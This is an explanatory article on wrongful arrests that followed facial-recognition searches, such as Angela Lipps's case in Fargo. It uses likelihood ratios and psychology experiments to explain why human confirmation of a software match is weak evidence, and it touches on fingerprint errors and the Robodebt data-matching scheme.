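In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identification, including a US Army ID, to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in West Fargo, a neighboring city, were investigating a similar fraud and ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, whose gallery holds billions of photographs copied from the web. The software picked out a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026).

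West Fargo's police gave this result to Fargo's police, who had asked for it, but did not charge Lipps themselves. West Fargo's police said in a statement quoted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* that their detectives lacked the evidence to charge anyone.

A Fargo detective then compared the bank's security video with Lipps's social media accounts and Tennessee license photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed*. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that he wrote in court documents that she appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. It also reports that nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. Her public defender, Jay Greenwood, told KFGO, a local radio station, that the investigation more or less ended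 with this comparison. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, told CNN that investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI". But Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*, found it unclear what other evidence tied Lipps to the frauds.

A judge signed a warrant on July 1, and federal marshals arrested Lipps on July 14. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to Fargo, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Greenwood asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee while the thief was in Fargo, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Lipps left jail on Christmas Eve after more than five months. By then she had lost her home and her car.

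The face match may not explain all of the time she spent in jail. According to her own lawsuit, Tennessee authorities were resolving alleged probation violations, unrelated to the frauds, before they handed her over. Fargo's police say they didn't learn that she was in custody until December 5, although her lawyers told CNN they had seen a July 14 email informing North Dakota officials of the arrest. According to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), the detective and the prosecutor interviewed her on December 19 and agreed to drop the case four days later, though they could have looked for the same bank records in June.

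### What the police admitted and what Lipps alleges

Zibolski at first defended the investigation, pointing out that a prosecutor had reviewed it and a judge had found probable cause. On March 24, 2026, he acknowledged several errors. West Fargo had searched the photograph from the fake ID, and Fargo's detectives had wrongly assumed it had also searched the surveillance pictures. Fargo should have sent those pictures to the state's intelligence center, whose staff are trained in face recognition. When the department finally did, the center suggested other potential suspects. Zibolski apologized for any damage to public trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

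He also pointed out that the photograph on a fake ID does not necessarily show the person using it. If the thief in the bank had copied Lipps's picture from social media onto the card, the software could have matched it perfectly to Lipps, who would have been another victim of the fraud.

Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million on September 15, 2026. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest tied to facial recognition* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports her allegations that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not match the woman in the video, and that he failed to disclose that the search had used the ID photograph. She also alleges that she and the woman differed in build, facial features and tattoos. Her complaint says that the state intelligence center, too, named her as a possible lead. This is hard to reconcile with Zibolski's account, though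 both could be true if the center had received only the ID photograph.

Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the city denied all of her allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would bar her from refiling it. Prosecutors dropped the criminal charges without prejudice, so they could still refile them. Her lawyer complained that nobody had formally cleared her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

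### Why a resemblance proves so little after a face search

Even if Lipps did look like the woman in the video, as the city says, the resemblance would be weak evidence against her, because a face search selects people who resemble the person in the probe image. An innocent woman selected by the search will usually look like the culprit too.

The search in this case used the ID photograph and the detective looked at the video, so he had a new picture. But someone who shows a fake ID to a bank teller needs to look reasonably like the photograph on it, even if it is of someone else, so people who resemble the photograph will tend to resemble the woman in the video too. The video gave the detective a good opportunity to rule Lipps out, but she was still likely to resemble that woman.

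A likelihood ratio shows how much such evidence is worth. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if guilty ÷ probability of the evidence if innocent)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the evidence is worthless. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument.

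Suppose the police find a man's wallet at the scene of a robbery, and think it equally likely that he is the robber or that he lost it earlier. An officer compares his photograph with the security video. She says "same person" for 90% of actual culprits and 5% of random strangers. The police didn't pick him for his looks, so if he is innocent, the 5% rate applies to him. If she says "same person", the odds that he is the robber rise by a factor of 90 ÷ 5 = 18, from 1:1 to 18:1, and the probability rises from 50% to about 95%.

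Now suppose a face search produced his name instead. The odds are again even before the officer looks, and she is as careful and skilled as before. If he is innocent, he is a lookalike, and she says "same person" for 60% of lookalikes. The ratio is therefore only 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, and her judgment raises the probability that he is the culprit from 50% to 60%. Of 200 such candidates, half of them guilty, she would accept 90 culprits and 60 lookalikes, so 90 of her 150 acceptances would be correct.

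Evidence unrelated to the candidate's face can be far stronger. Suppose the crime took place in Fargo, the candidate lives in Tennessee, and records show his phone was in Fargo that day. This might be true of 80% of guilty candidates, since some leave their phones at home, but only 0.1% of innocent ones, since looking like the robber doesn't make a man more likely than his neighbors to have visited Fargo. The phone evidence is therefore 800 times more likely if he is guilty, and it raises the probability of his guilt to about 99.9%.

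| Illustrative evidence | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer says "same person" about a man found through his wallet | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% | 67% |
| Officer says "same person" about a man found by a face search | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| Phone was in the distant city where the crime took place | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 99.9% | 99% |

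The last column matters because even odds of guilt may be too high a starting estimate. If the culprit usually isn't in the gallery, most candidates an officer reviews are innocent. A candidate would then probably be innocent even if the officer agreed with the match, while the phone records would still make a strong case against them.

In the example, the officer's comparison raised the probability of a correct match only from 50% to 60%. A prosecutor could argue that 60% may well be enough for probable cause, which US courts don't define as a percentage. But if 60% justifies an arrest, nearly all of the justification comes from the search, and the rule against relying solely on a match accomplishes very little.

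The argument is sensitive to the 60% figure. If officers accepted only 10% of lookalikes, the ratio would be 9, and their agreement would raise the probability from 50% to 90%. The true rate depends on the reviewer, the quality of the pictures and the size of the gallery, and Clearview's gallery is enormous. The ACLU of Florida cites average error rates of about 30% for professional examiners on simulated tasks, so 10% seems optimistic for a detective with a grainy video. Whatever the exact rate, people will accept lookalikes more often than random strangers, so the comparison must be weaker evidence after a face search than it would be otherwise.

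A glance works much better for checking a license plate match than a face match, because even similar-looking plates have different characters, while two people can have nearly the same face.

### What a different officer would change

The resemblance is one problem with a detective's own comparison. He also knows which face the software chose, and he may badly want to solve the case. Assigning the comparison to somebody else solves only some of these problems.

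| Problem | Would a different officer solve it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| He uses the same information as the software | No | Evidence that doesn't depend on the candidate's face |
| He knows the software's answer | Only if nobody tells her the answer | Several candidates in random order, without scores |
| He has a stake in the case | Yes, if she has no part in the investigation | A reviewer from another unit |

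Suppose a second officer also accepts 90% of culprits and 60% of lookalikes, and her mistakes are unrelated to the first officer's. If both say "same person", the combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which raises the probability from 50% to 69%. Getting past 95% would take eight such officers in total. These figures are too optimistic, because a lookalike who fools one officer is more likely to fool the next.

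The Jacksonville Beach lawsuit describes what can happen when an officer knows the software's result. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's with him. An officer photographed a computer screen showing the security video, and a sergeant at another agency apparently ran a face search on the photographs. The sergeant reported that Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match on facial features."

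The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, called Dillon and, as Dillon remembers it, said he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was "convinced" that Dillon was the man. Dillon replied that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He alleges that O'Connell never checked the video for it, and did not tell the judge about the call or about a license plate search that had found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the county. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a reviewer who did not know about the 93% might have taken the scar more seriously.

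Zibolski first defended the Lipps case by pointing to the prosecutor and the judge, who had no personal stake in it. Their review is valuable, but they usually have to rely on what the detective tells them. According to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, the charging documents said that Fargo police had used face recognition to identify Lipps as the woman in the surveillance videos. A judge would naturally conclude that the software and the detective had both recognized her in the video, but West Fargo police had run the search on a different picture.

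The ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* describes a similar case, in which Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Bank investigators had sent the culprit's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) reports that the detective who applied for the warrant claimed to have confirmed the identification by comparing photographs. None of them seems to have asked where Williams was on the days of the withdrawals.

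### Why lineups have the same problem

A witness at least has her own memory of the culprit, but a lineup can make poor use of that memory if the suspect came from a face search.

In a typical photo lineup, the police place the suspect's picture among five "fillers", people they know to be innocent. They choose fillers who look like the suspect so that he doesn't stand out. If the suspect is innocent and the police found him through something unrelated to his appearance, such as his wallet, he should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and a witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six.

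A face search weakens the protection a lineup gives an innocent suspect. He is in the lineup because he looks like the culprit, and the fillers are chosen to resemble him, so he will usually be the closest of the six to the witness's memory. She can follow her instructions, try hard to be fair, and still pick him with great confidence.

To use invented numbers again, suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. Suppose they pick an innocent one 10% of the time if a wallet led police to him, and 40% of the time if a face search did. A guilty suspect is then 6 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one after a wallet, but only 1.5 times as likely after a face search. Starting from even odds, a witness's choice would raise the probability of guilt to 86% after a wallet and 60% after a face search. The legal scholar Henry Perritt, quoted by the ACLU of Maryland, wrote that the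 witness's choice may be so closely tied to the computer's match "that it lacks independence".

In Dillon's case the witness was the restaurant's manager, who had been working that night but was too busy to follow what the man said to the girl. Two months later she picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had also told the police that the culprit was a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lived 300 miles away. By Dillon's account, the warrant application left out both facts. It did mention that she had picked the same man the face search had, as though this were a second confirmation.

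The ACLU of Florida counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests that followed face searches, and says that in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. Because the count includes only wrongful arrests, it can't be used to estimate how often a lineup after a search leads to the right person, but the cases do show that a witness's agreement is a poor safeguard against a lookalike.

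The police could try to find fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does. This would remove an innocent suspect's disadvantage, but it would also make a guilty suspect harder to recognize. The obvious way to find five such people is also another face search. Detroit avoids this problem by requiring other evidence before a lineup.

### Alonzo Sawyer and recognition by an acquaintance

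People recognize friends far more easily than strangers, from a poor picture or even from the way they walk. An identification by somebody who knows the suspect well can therefore corroborate a face match, because it draws on information that the software didn't use. Whether it does depends on how well that person knows the suspect.

In March 2022 a man punched a Maryland bus driver and stole her phone. *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?*, a New Yorker article reposted by Reader Supported News, describes how an analyst in a county prosecutor's office ran a picture of the attacker through a face search. Alonzo Sawyer, a man in his fifties, stood out to the analyst among the possible matches. Transit police detectives looked into his background and learned he had recently been on probation.

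Sawyer told the police that the pictures weren't of him, but his probation officer viewed the footage and identified him as the attacker. The officer had met him only twice, briefly, according to Startups Nations' *Faulty Facial Recognition Leads to False Imprisonment*, which relies on the New Yorker's reporting. The officer would therefore have known Sawyer's face a little better than a stranger, but probably not well enough to tell him from a close lookalike. He may also have guessed whom the police suspected, since they had come to him about one of the people he supervised. His identification would have been stronger evidence if he had seen the picture in a bulletin and named Sawyer without being asked.

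Sawyer's wife knew him much better and said the man in the video was someone else. The police had some reason to discount this, since a wife may lie to protect her husband, but they could check the reasons she gave. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Pitches In To Help Cops Arrest A Maryland Man* lists several: Sawyer was taller than the attacker, he had facial hair and gaps between his teeth, and his right foot turned outward when he walked. A detective could have estimated the attacker's height from the fittings of the bus without trusting her. Sawyer was seven inches taller and 20 years older than the man the police arrested next.

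### What a comparison can add

The best defense of an officer's comparison is that she can reject the candidate and look at things the software ignored.

An officer's rejection of a match is more informative than her acceptance, even with the pessimistic numbers used above. If she accepts 90% of culprits and 60% of lookalikes, she rejects 10% of culprits and 40% of lookalikes. Her "no" multiplies the odds of innocence by four, which lowers the probability of guilt from 50% to 20%, while her "yes" raises it only to 60%. A plain physical difference can rule out a suspect entirely. If Lipps is right that her build and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video, a careful comparison should have ended the case quickly.

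A comparison can also support a match if it reveals a distinctive mark. Face search software crops the picture to the face, so it ignores a tattoo on the wrist. If the video clearly shows a swallow tattooed on the thief's left wrist, and the candidate has the same tattoo in the same place, that is excellent evidence, because lookalikes are no more likely than other people to have that tattoo. If the tattoo would match for 90% of guilty candidates and 0.1% of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is 900, slightly higher than that of the phone records.

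Scars on the face are less useful for this purpose. A scar there is inside the cropped picture, so it may have helped put the candidate on the list, and it is hard to tell how much. If the candidate has a scar and the culprit shows none, that still counts in the candidate's favor, provided the video is sharp enough to show one. According to Dillon's complaint, the search pictures were shadowed and low-resolution, so the scar might not have shown up in them. O'Connell could have checked the original video or looked for better footage from the culprit's earlier visits.

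Build and hair could in principle have added some evidence, because the Fargo detective cited both and a face search largely ignores them. But a thief can wear a wig, and many women have a similar build and haircut. If one in three does, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 3. Combined with the 1.5 for the face, a ratio of 3 would raise the probability from 50% to about 82%, or from 10% to 33%. This also assumes that the detective would have noticed and recorded a mismatch, but an officer who expects to see the same woman can easily decide that two blurry figures have the same build.

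Police can reduce this risk by having someone write down the culprit's height, build and visible marks from the video before seeing any candidate. The description can then contradict the match, and nobody can adjust it to fit the suspect. A judge should give very little weight to a claim in an application that "the features match", but should take seriously a claim that the same tattoo appears in the video and on the suspect's wrist.

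The Fargo Police Department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), issued the day after Zibolski's press conference, treats a match as a lead and tells detectives to submit all the probe images from an incident. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, the detective must also review it with a supervisor to make sure that "additional independent investigative steps and evidence" support the match. The policy's examples of ways to confirm an identity include interviews, phone data, bank records and a review of open social media accounts. Bank records cleared Lipps, and social media could have helped her too if she had posted from Tennessee on the days of the frauds. But the detective in her case did look at her social media, apparently to see whether she resembled the woman in the video, and the new policy does not clearly prevent another detective from counting that as independent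 evidence.

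## How well people catch wrong matches: the experiments

The wallet and face-search examples used invented rates for how often an officer accepts a lookalike. Psychologists have measured how often people make such mistakes. They show participants pairs or lists of photographs in which they already know whether the same person appears twice, ask the participants to judge, and count the wrong answers.

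### Choosing from a candidate list

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the first published test with candidate lists like those reviewers see at work. The researchers took photographs from Australian passport applications and used a commercial program to search more than a million passport photographs for lookalikes. Each participant saw an applicant's photograph above those of eight candidates, in random order and without scores, and had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the candidates matched. In half the lists, the researchers had replaced the weakest lookalike with an older photograph of the applicant.

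| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Trained facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff did. The staff had been in the job for eight years on average, but the longest-serving did no better than the newest. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so an agency would probably gain more by testing its reviewers and choosing the best than by relying on experience.

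The examiners missed the right person about as often as everyone else. They did better because they picked the wrong person less often, and avoiding that error matters most before an arrest.

The test was harder than police work in some ways. Participants had 18 seconds per list, and a third of the applicants were children, whose faces change quickly. But in an earlier round without the time limit, 36 students got only 45% right even on adults. The test was also easier in one way, because the photographs were good ones taken under passport rules, while a detective may have a blurry still.

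White and colleagues compare their results with a 1999 experiment in which people looked for a face among ten others and erred about 30% of the time. They suggest that their own test was harder because software searching a million photographs finds closer lookalikes than a researcher can find by hand. This fits the argument that resemblance is weak evidence of identity after a face search.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found similar errors when passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. Natural talent may help as much as training. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports that seven "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces, scored 76% on the candidate-list test, against 69% for examiners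 and 46% for students.

### What the reviewer already knows

White's participants did not know which candidate the software had rated as the best match. Most real reviewers do, and Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much this knowledge affects their judgments. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and later excluded 33 who had misjudged two easy pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The other groups read that a computer, or another person, had already judged each pair to be "same person" or "different people". For each pair, half of the volunteers in these groups saw the label "same person" and half saw "different people", regardless of the correct answer.

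| What volunteers read | Wrong matches they accepted | Correct matches they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than said they distrusted a computer's. A colleague's signature on a match may therefore sway a second reviewer as much as the software's ranking does.

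The researchers analyzed the answers with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a person can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones and how much resemblance the person requires before saying "same". The labels had no measurable effect on the volunteers' ability to tell matches from non-matches, but they did change how much resemblance the volunteers required. If that is right, telling reviewers to look more carefully won't remove the bias, because it doesn't come from a failure to look.

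The label had a real but modest effect. Volunteers who read "same person" still rejected three out of four wrong matches. However, someone who reviews a face match is always in the position of that group. The label also made a volunteer's acceptance somewhat weaker evidence that a match was correct. The likelihood ratio, which is the acceptance rate for correct matches divided by the rate for wrong ones, was 72 ÷ 25 = 2.9 with that label and 70 ÷ 19 = 3.7 without one.

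Other researchers have found the same kind of bias. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), participants followed on-screen labels even when told to ignore them. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the bias grows when masks cover the faces, so it may be worse for poor images in general.

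Information about the candidates can also mislead a reviewer. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people online to act as examiners. In one task, participants compared an armed robber with three candidates, whom the researchers had randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate scored 98 as looking most like the robber but were no more likely to identify him as the robber.

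In another task, the researchers gave the candidates random biographies. Of the participants who picked anyone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes. Another 26% chose a man who, according to his biography, was in prison on the day of the robbery. Garvie noted in a 2021 affidavit that real candidate lists may also display arrest histories.

This experiment is weak evidence that biographies mislead people more than scores do, because the biographies were shown with Black faces and the scores with white ones, and 86% of participants failed an attention check. More worryingly, 74% of participants picked someone in the first task and 57% did in the second, although every candidate was presumably innocent.

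### Fingerprint examiners and the order of the list

Volunteers may take less care than professionals whose mistakes can send someone to prison. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues tested 23 working fingerprint examiners without their knowledge (*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, 2012). The examiners used an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which searches a database for prints similar to one from a crime scene and returns a ranked list, much as a face search does.

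For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) prepared 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality and, for each one, lists of 10 or 20 candidates. Some lists had the correct print at or near the top, and others had it at or near the bottom. Most didn't contain it, because that is what examiners are used to. The researchers also changed the scores in some lists. Examiners received 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework, which came to 55,200 comparisons.

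The order of the list affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent little time on a comparison. When they identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even when the correct print was further down. The scores had no effect. The fingerprint system is old, but this study gives stronger evidence of how professionals behave than the face experiments do, because the examiners thought the cases were real.

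### The Mayfield error and blind verification

On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 191 people. Spanish police found a partial fingerprint on a plastic bag that had held detonators, and the FBI searched its own database for a match. On March 19 the FBI's laboratory identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, the Oregon lawyer, according to *Badly Mistaken Identity* (2006). His prints were on file because he had served in the military. An examiner named Green made the match, and two others, Massey and Wieners, agreed. *The Mayfield Affair* (2015), a Dearborn Schools case study for students, reports that the examiners called it a "100 % positive identification".

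FBI agents arrested Mayfield on May 6. He spent 14 days in custody before the FBI examined the prints of another man, Daoud, withdrew its identification of Mayfield and apologized, according to a summary of a later official review that the bookseller Buscalibre reprints.

Several experienced people made the same mistake, probably for two reasons. The prints were remarkably similar, which Dror and Wertheim attribute to the system's ability to search tens of millions of prints for the closest ones. The later examiners also knew Green's conclusion. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reports that an international panel reviewing the case for the FBI found that this knowledge had "tainted" the later examinations.

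The panel recommended blind verification and wanted examiners to document every step, including any differences between the prints and how they explained those differences. In its 2006 review, the Inspector General's office supported blind verification with "decoy non-matches", which are pairs of prints from different people that the laboratory mixes in with real cases.

The decoys are needed because a verifier can often guess the first examiner's answer. If she receives only pairs that a colleague has matched, she knows his answer before she opens the file, even if nobody wrote it down. Making a third of the files decoys means she can't assume he found a match, so she has to examine the prints.

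Nobody can know whether blind verification would have caught the error in Mayfield's case, since a blind verifier might have misread the prints as Green did. But what examiners know about a case can change their judgments. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after learning that the suspect had supposedly confessed or had a confirmed alibi.

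### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers passes a wrong match 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will pass it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the chance that both pass it is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is each reviewer's chance of passing a wrong match and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's error has no bearing on the other's, and 1 if they always make the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both pass 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5% of wrong matches, more than twice as many as two independent reviewers would.

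| Correlation | Wrong matches that both pass | Chance that the second reviewer passes a wrong match that the first has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

The last column shows how often the second reviewer clears an innocent person whom the first reviewer failed to clear. This rate is 70% when the reviewers' errors are independent, but falls to 35% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

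Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some wrong matches are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the wrong matches are poor resemblances, which each reviewer passes 5% of the time, and half are close lookalikes, which each passes 55% of the time. Each reviewer still passes 30% overall. But the two reviewers pass the same match in 0.25% of the poor resemblances and about 30% of the close lookalikes, or roughly 15% of all wrong matches, which gives a correlation of about 0.3. Blind review can remove the correlation that comes from knowing a colleague's answer, but some will remain because both reviewers are looking at the same two faces.

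None of the experiments described here reports this correlation for police reviewers, so 0.5 is only an illustration. There is some evidence that the correlation isn't zero. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of people compared faces more accurately than individuals did, but less accurately than they would have if the two people's errors had been independent.

A second reviewer will also reject some correct matches. If each reviewer accepts 90% of correct matches and their errors are independent, only 81% will pass both.

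### Combining separate judgments

The largest test of face specialists so far suggests a better way to use two opinions. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 184 people 20 very difficult pairs of faces. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Everyone except the students had three months and could use their own tools, so the examiners could work much as they do on real cases.

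The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect result scores 1.

| Who judged the pairs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| 57 facial examiners, each alone | 0.93 |
| 30 facial reviewers, trained for faster and less rigorous work | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognizers | 0.83 |
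| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |
| Ten students, averaged | 0.88 |
| Four facial examiners, averaged | 1.0 |
| One facial examiner and the best algorithm, averaged | 1.0 |

These results are much more encouraging than White's. When two photographs showed different people, examiners rated the pair +3, a confident match, less than 1% of the time. But every group of face specialists included at least one person who scored below the typical student.

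The researchers averaged ratings that each person had given without seeing anyone else's or the algorithm's, so one examiner's correct answer could offset another's mistake. An examiner who knows a colleague's answer may drift toward it, as Howard's volunteers did. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was also more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. Phillips and colleagues infer that people and algorithms have different strengths and weaknesses, so their errors overlap less.

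Examiners in the study did not see each other's answers, so it can't show how much accuracy they would have lost if they had. NIST, where Phillips works, acknowledges that nobody tested the combination of examiner and algorithm in real casework. Phillips's team chose the pairs before the algorithm judged them, whereas a police search picks out a candidate because the algorithm gave him a high score. Averaging that score with an examiner's rating would therefore help less in a police search.

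### Does human review make a good system worse?

People who would let officials act directly on an accurate system's outputs can cite *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). Its 129 participants judged 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. After each judgment, they saw a simulated algorithm's answer and could change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the algorithm was right 92.3% of the time.

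| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 65.3% |
| Participants after seeing the algorithm's answer | 78.9% |
| The algorithm alone | 92.3% |

The algorithm helped people, but they would have done better by copying its answer every time. They kept many of their own wrong answers when the algorithm was right. They were also bad at catching its errors. On the six pairs it got wrong, they gave up a correct answer 138 times, most often when they had only been guessing. Hua and colleagues note that in several earlier studies, people with an algorithm's help also did worse than the algorithm alone.

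Errors may be even harder to catch when they are rare. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people checking photo IDs missed more impostors when only one ID in ten was false. A reviewer at an accurate passport gate would see impostors far less often than that.

This is good evidence against letting an untrained person make the final decision in a few seconds, but it doesn't show that human judgment has nothing to add. Like Phillips's examiners, Hua's participants formed an opinion before they saw the algorithm's answer, but they then combined the two opinions themselves and did so badly. Phillips's team combined them with a fixed formula, and the result was better than either the typical examiner or the algorithm alone. An agency that asks for a separate first judgment should therefore keep it on record and give it weight, instead of letting the reviewer replace it.

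Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for an arrest. If police may act only on matches that the software reports and a reviewer confirms, the reviewer can discard matches but can't turn a rejected candidate into a suspect. Howard's volunteers, after reading "same person", discarded 75% of the wrong matches and 28% of the correct ones. Losing that many correct matches to remove most of the wrong ones could be acceptable for a police force, though not for a passport gate.

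The objection is even weaker for searches without a threshold, because the software makes no decision that a human could spoil. A person has to decide whether the culprit is on the list, and White's results suggest that it should be a trained examiner.

### Ways to make reviewers more independent

Researchers and forensic laboratories have suggested several procedures to stop a reviewer from relying on the software or a colleague. Most of the experiments show that a particular piece of information biases people, but few test whether hiding it in everyday work reduces wrongful identifications.

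| Procedure | What researchers have tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the software's scores | Scores changed how similar faces looked to volunteers, but not whom they picked, and had no effect on fingerprint examiners | Hiding scores in face searches by police |
| Shuffle the candidates | Fingerprint examiners made more false identifications from the top of the list | Shuffling as a routine practice |
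| Record features before comparison | Seeing another print changed how examiners judged the crime-scene print | A similar rule for faces |
| Hide the first reviewer's conclusion | Volunteers accepted more wrong matches after reading that someone had said "same person" | Blind verification of every face match |
| Insert known false matches | Researchers secretly added correct prints to real casework | Routine use of known-innocent faces |

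Hiding the scores has almost no downside, but the evidence suggests that it won't achieve much alone. Shuffling has better support, but it hides the software's ranking, which contains real information. Without that ranking, an examiner must study the twentieth candidate as carefully as the first. Police lists can be much longer than twenty. Garvie cites a New York case in which the person police eventually charged had ranked 319th. Shuffling also doesn't make people good at the task. White's participants got half of their lists wrong even though the lists were shuffled and had no scores.

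*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) reports that the Dutch national police were considering both changes for fingerprints but wanted more research first. They already make examiners analyze the crime-scene print before seeing any candidate, because examiners who notice a feature in a clear database print may then think they see it in a smudged crime-scene print. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim also found that examiners were more inclined to call a crime-scene print good enough to use when they saw it beside someone else's print than when they saw it alone, even if it was highly unsuitable. Face examiners could also study the probe image first, noting the shape of the ears and any scars before opening the candidate list.

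Stewart and Kukucka suggest a compromise for scores and rankings. The reviewer would record a decision without seeing them, then see them and have the chance to change it, and both decisions would be kept on file. This wouldn't necessarily prevent bias, but a supervisor or defense lawyer could see if she first rejected a man and then accepted him after learning that the software ranked him first. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest having a qualified colleague verify every judgment blind.

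Their most useful proposal may be to add faces of people known to be innocent to the list, such as people who had died before the crime. In an ordinary search, nobody can tell at the time whether the reviewer has picked the wrong person, but picking someone who was already dead is certainly a mistake. An agency that did this in 200 searches could count how often each reviewer chose one of these faces, and retrain or replace those who did so often. The added faces would need to resemble the culprit about as closely as the real candidates do, which probably means running the same software on a gallery of dead people. Dror's team did something similar with fingerprints by slipping the correct prints into examiners' ordinary work over a remote connection. White and colleagues propose adding known matches to face searches in the same way, which would show how often reviewers overlook the right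 person.

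## Benefit and voter-roll decisions made on data matches

Data matches usually go wrong because a record is out of date or doesn't measure what the agency needs to know, whereas someone comparing two photographs may simply misjudge them. Checking another record will often correct a bad match, but having clerks review the same records more carefully won't. Agencies in Australia, Michigan, Britain and Texas have all acted on matches without checking another record.

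### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings determine their benefit for that fortnight. The tax office holds the total that each employer paid them over the year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the two to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor cited in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the department spread many people's annual income evenly over the year and claimed a debt based on the difference between this average and what they had reported.

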